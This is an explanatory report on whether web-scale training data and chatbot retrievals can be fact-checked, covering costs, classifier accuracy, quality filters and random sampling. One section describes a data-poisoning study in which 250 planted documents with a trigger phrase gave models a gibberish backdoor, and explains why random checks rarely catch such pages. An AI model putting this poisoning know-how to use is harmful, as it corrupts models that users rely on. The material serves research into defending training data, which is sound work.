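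The number of fact-checking projects is falling. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counts 437 active projects in June 2026, after more than 30 stopped and only 10 started in 2025. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) surveyed 141 organisations. Of these, 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time employees, and 76% of those that described their finances said they were vulnerable or in crisis.

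AI generates a growing share of the web's text. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* reports an estimate that about 35% of newly published English-language websites were wholly or partly AI-generated by mid-2025. If that share applied to the 0.7 billion new addresses in August, 245 million of them would contain AI text, or about 32,000 for every fact-check published in a month. This figure is rough because some of those addresses are old pages that the crawler had not visited before, and many are not in English.

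Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of pages in the whole archive, including old ones, contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, and almost four-fifths of the increase since 2021 came from the lowest-ranked 99% of domains, where ratings are probably rarest. AI text isn't necessarily misleading, and a small business may use it only to improve the writing on its homepage. But producing AI text in quantity takes little effort, while a fact-check still takes a journalist's time.

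### The price of checking every claim

An automated system could check more pages than people can. The total cost depends heavily on two assumptions, the number of claims per page and the price of a check:

| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pages | 2.14 billion | August 2026 release |
| Claims to check per page | 10 | Assumption |
| Claims in total | 21.4 billion | 2.14 billion × 10 |
| Price of one check | 1 cent | Assumption |
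| Cost of checking one release | $214 million | 21.4 billion × 1 cent |

The total would be $21 million at a tenth of a cent per check and $2.1 billion at ten cents. Checking only new addresses would cost about $70 million a month at one cent each. The largest AI companies could probably afford that, so price alone doesn't rule out checking a whole release.

Accuracy is a bigger problem. Suppose 1% of pages are misleading, and a system catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. It would flag about 17 million misleading pages and 106 million fair ones, so only 14% of the flagged pages would be misleading. A developer might accept losing 5% of the fair pages if the errors were random, but they probably wouldn't be, since the models in the outlet-rating experiments wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than other reliable ones.

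The estimate covers only the claims a page makes. An omission-aware system such as TRACER would also have to search for the facts each page leaves out, which would add to the cost.

### Fact-checking with and without curated evidence

How well models check claims depends largely on the evidence they have. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or answer that they lacked information.

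Standard models that saw only the claim and who had made it scored a macro F1 of roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Random guessing among the six ratings would score at most 0.17. Some low scores may reflect caution, because a model could decline to choose a rating. The table shows how the scores changed with different kinds of help:

| Help | Change in macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | +0.06 on average where it helped; −0.03 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
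| Web search, GPT-4o | +0.50 |
| Web search, GPT-4o mini | +0.35 |
| Web search, Gemini models | Below the versions without search |
| Summaries of PolitiFact articles, standard models | +0.26 to +0.66 |

The researchers describe the gains from web search as moderate, but the gains varied widely by company. The GPT models that could search the web linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in about 45% of their answers. The Gemini models almost never provided a link.

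The curated evidence consisted of summaries from a database of 24,451 PolitiFact articles. With these summaries, the best model, GPT-4o, reached an F1 of 0.90. The summaries raised scores by an average of 233% across all the models, a figure that is large partly because the starting scores were low.

However, each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. When the system retrieved six summaries, the right one was among them 98% of the time, so a model could do well by finding it and copying the verdict. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the main limitation is access to the right information, not how models reason over it. Their experiment can't separate the two, because the information included the answer. In the half-truth benchmark, where the evidence came without PolitiFact's ruling, the best F1 scores on half-true claims were only slightly above 60%. The comparison is loose because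 the labels and models differed, but it suggests that models have difficulty weighing evidence even when someone else has collected it.

The 15 models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may search better. Most of the claims were also old enough for PolitiFact's verdict to be online, which wouldn't be true of breaking news.

The result is encouraging for claims that someone has already checked. A system could match one fact-check to every web page that repeats the claim, which would make much better use of those 91,000 articles a year. It would do little for claims that no journalist has examined, and PolitiFact is unlikely to check claims about Harbour Café.

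### What quality filters measure

Developers who train on web archives don't check every claim. They use filters, which cost very little per page. Simple rules remove pages with too little text or too much repetition, and another step removes near-identical copies. A classifier then gives each remaining page a quality score. In one common design, developers train the classifier to distinguish reference texts, such as encyclopedia articles, from ordinary web pages. The score of a page *d* is then roughly

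*q*(*d*) = P(reference text | words in *d*)

and developers keep the pages with high scores. In another design, a language model rates a sample of pages for educational value, and a small classifier learns to predict those ratings for the rest.

Some filters are ready-made. In 2025, Common Crawl supplemented its archive with IBM's GneissWeb annotations, which label pages by quality and by topics such as medicine, education and technology.

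A score like this depends on how a page is written, not on whether outside evidence supports it. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) found that one quality filter's scores were unrelated to factuality. Some newer classifiers may favour accurate pages more, but a carefully edited half-truth may still score higher than an honest but clumsy forum post.

Removing copies may partly protect against the kind of repetition effect seen in the experiments with conflicting tables, at least for text copied word for word. It would help less against a story that a language model has rewritten a hundred times.

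Filtering by links has a different drawback, since it can discard useful sources along with AI text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 11.6% of pages in the highest-ranked tier of domains contained AI text, compared with 27.5% in the lowest, so keeping only high-ranked domains would remove a lot of it. But the two lowest tiers also include a Zurich city council, a pizza restaurant and a Swedish rabbit breeder. Dropping those tiers might discard the health office's report together with the local newspaper's item.

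### What a random sample can find

If checking everything is too expensive, a developer could check a random sample. Samples work well for measuring common features. Visokay and colleagues analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 releases, an average of about 72,000 per release, and estimated the share of pages with AI text in August 2026 to within about one percentage point.

Rare pages are much harder to find this way. Suppose someone plants 250 pages in a collection of a billion, and checkers read a random million. Each planted page has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being in the sample, so the probability that the sample contains at least one of them is

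1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22

To have a 95% chance of finding a planted page, the checkers would have to read about 12 million pages and recognise any planted page among them. If they recognised only half the planted pages they read, the probability of finding one in a sample of a million would fall from 22% to about 12%.

Finding one page also leaves the other 249 in place. Investigators might trace the rest from it if the pages have the same owner or repeat the same phrases. DFRLab found about 40,000 Pravda network articles in Common Crawl because it knew which websites to search for. Investigators would have no such lead for accurate articles on unconnected websites.

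### The experiment with 250 documents

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They tested a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger phrase. In this case, the backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish. Most of the planted documents began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words).

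The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 planted documents in the training data. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

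Previous research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. If the attacker instead needs a roughly constant number of documents, adding clean data gives little protection. Random checks wouldn't help much either. To be confident of stopping an attack that uses 250 planted documents, checkers would have to reduce them to 100, which would mean reading about 60% of the collection at random, even if they recognised every planted document.

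But these documents contained a trigger and gibberish rather than accurate but misleading text, so the experiment doesn't show that 250 misleading articles could change what a model says about vaccines. An attacker can choose a trigger that appears nowhere else in the training data, so the model isn't trained on any other response to it. Misleading articles about vaccines would be mixed in with a huge number of others on the same subject. A few slanted documents would be more likely to change what a model says in a data void, where little else has been written on the subject.

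Later training can also weaken a backdoor. In a related test, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, but it worked less and less often as the researchers continued training on clean text. A slanted account might fade in a similar way, unless later documents repeated it.

### True documents that mislead together

Even a perfect check of each document would miss a misleading pattern across many documents. Suppose a local newspaper publishes 50 accurate reports about hygiene failures at independent restaurants and none about similar failures at chains. Each report could pass a strict test for omissions, because a fair story about one restaurant doesn't have to mention the others. But a model trained on all 50 might learn to associate independent restaurants with poor hygiene.

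There is some evidence that training can affect how a model handles subjects its training documents don't cover. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes earlier research in which training models on a set of facts may also have made them more truthful about unrelated subjects, perhaps by shifting them toward a generally truthful persona. If a model can pick up a general trait from its training documents, it might also pick up a slant that no single document expresses. The earlier research concerned truthfulness, though, so it doesn't show that this happens with slanted news.

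To detect the newspaper's selective coverage, someone would have to compare it with the inspection records for all the town's restaurants. Nobody could compare every combination of pages this way, because the August release contains about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pairs, not counting larger groups. Checkers would have to choose which groups to examine, such as all the pages from one publisher or all the reports on one event.

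### Checking only what a chatbot retrieves

The most practical response to these numbers would be to check only the pages a chatbot retrieves to answer a question. In the credibility study by Vykopal and colleagues, the assistants cited an average of 6 to 20 sources per conversation, far fewer than 2 billion.

This would solve several problems. The user's question helps determine which omissions matter, whereas someone checking a page in advance has to guess what readers will want to know. The system can also look for evidence published since the page appeared, and it could use reliability estimates from cross-checking. Ratings would be more useful too, because chatbots tend to retrieve better-known sites. The GPT search models that DeVerna and colleagues tested mostly cited fact-checking sites, news outlets and government websites, and the news sites they cited tended to have high NewsGuard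 ratings. (They also tended to lean left.)

The savings are smaller than they first appear. With ten retrieved pages, ten claims per page and one cent per check, each answer would cost an extra dollar. After 214 million answers, the total would equal the cost of checking the whole August release. A system could reduce the cost by storing the results for popular pages and checking only the claims it uses in the answer. It would still have to check obscure pages from scratch, and these are the least likely to have a rating or a published fact-check.

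Retrieval-time checks also don't cover what a model has already learned, and chatbots often answer from memory without retrieving anything. The models in the bushfire experiment learned the phrase "arrests for arson" in training, so a checker would have had no retrieved passage to examine.

If a language model does the checking, its training also affects the results. The model has to decide which missing facts are important and whether a publisher is trustworthy, and it will rely partly on what it learned from unchecked pages. If its training data and the retrieved pages have the same slant, it may not detect that anything is missing.

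Developers could test the trained model instead of its training data, by asking it about subjects on which they know the full facts. Tian and Rizoiu did this with the bushfires, using only a few questions per model. This avoids having to read billions of pages, but it can detect a slant only on subjects that someone has thought to test.
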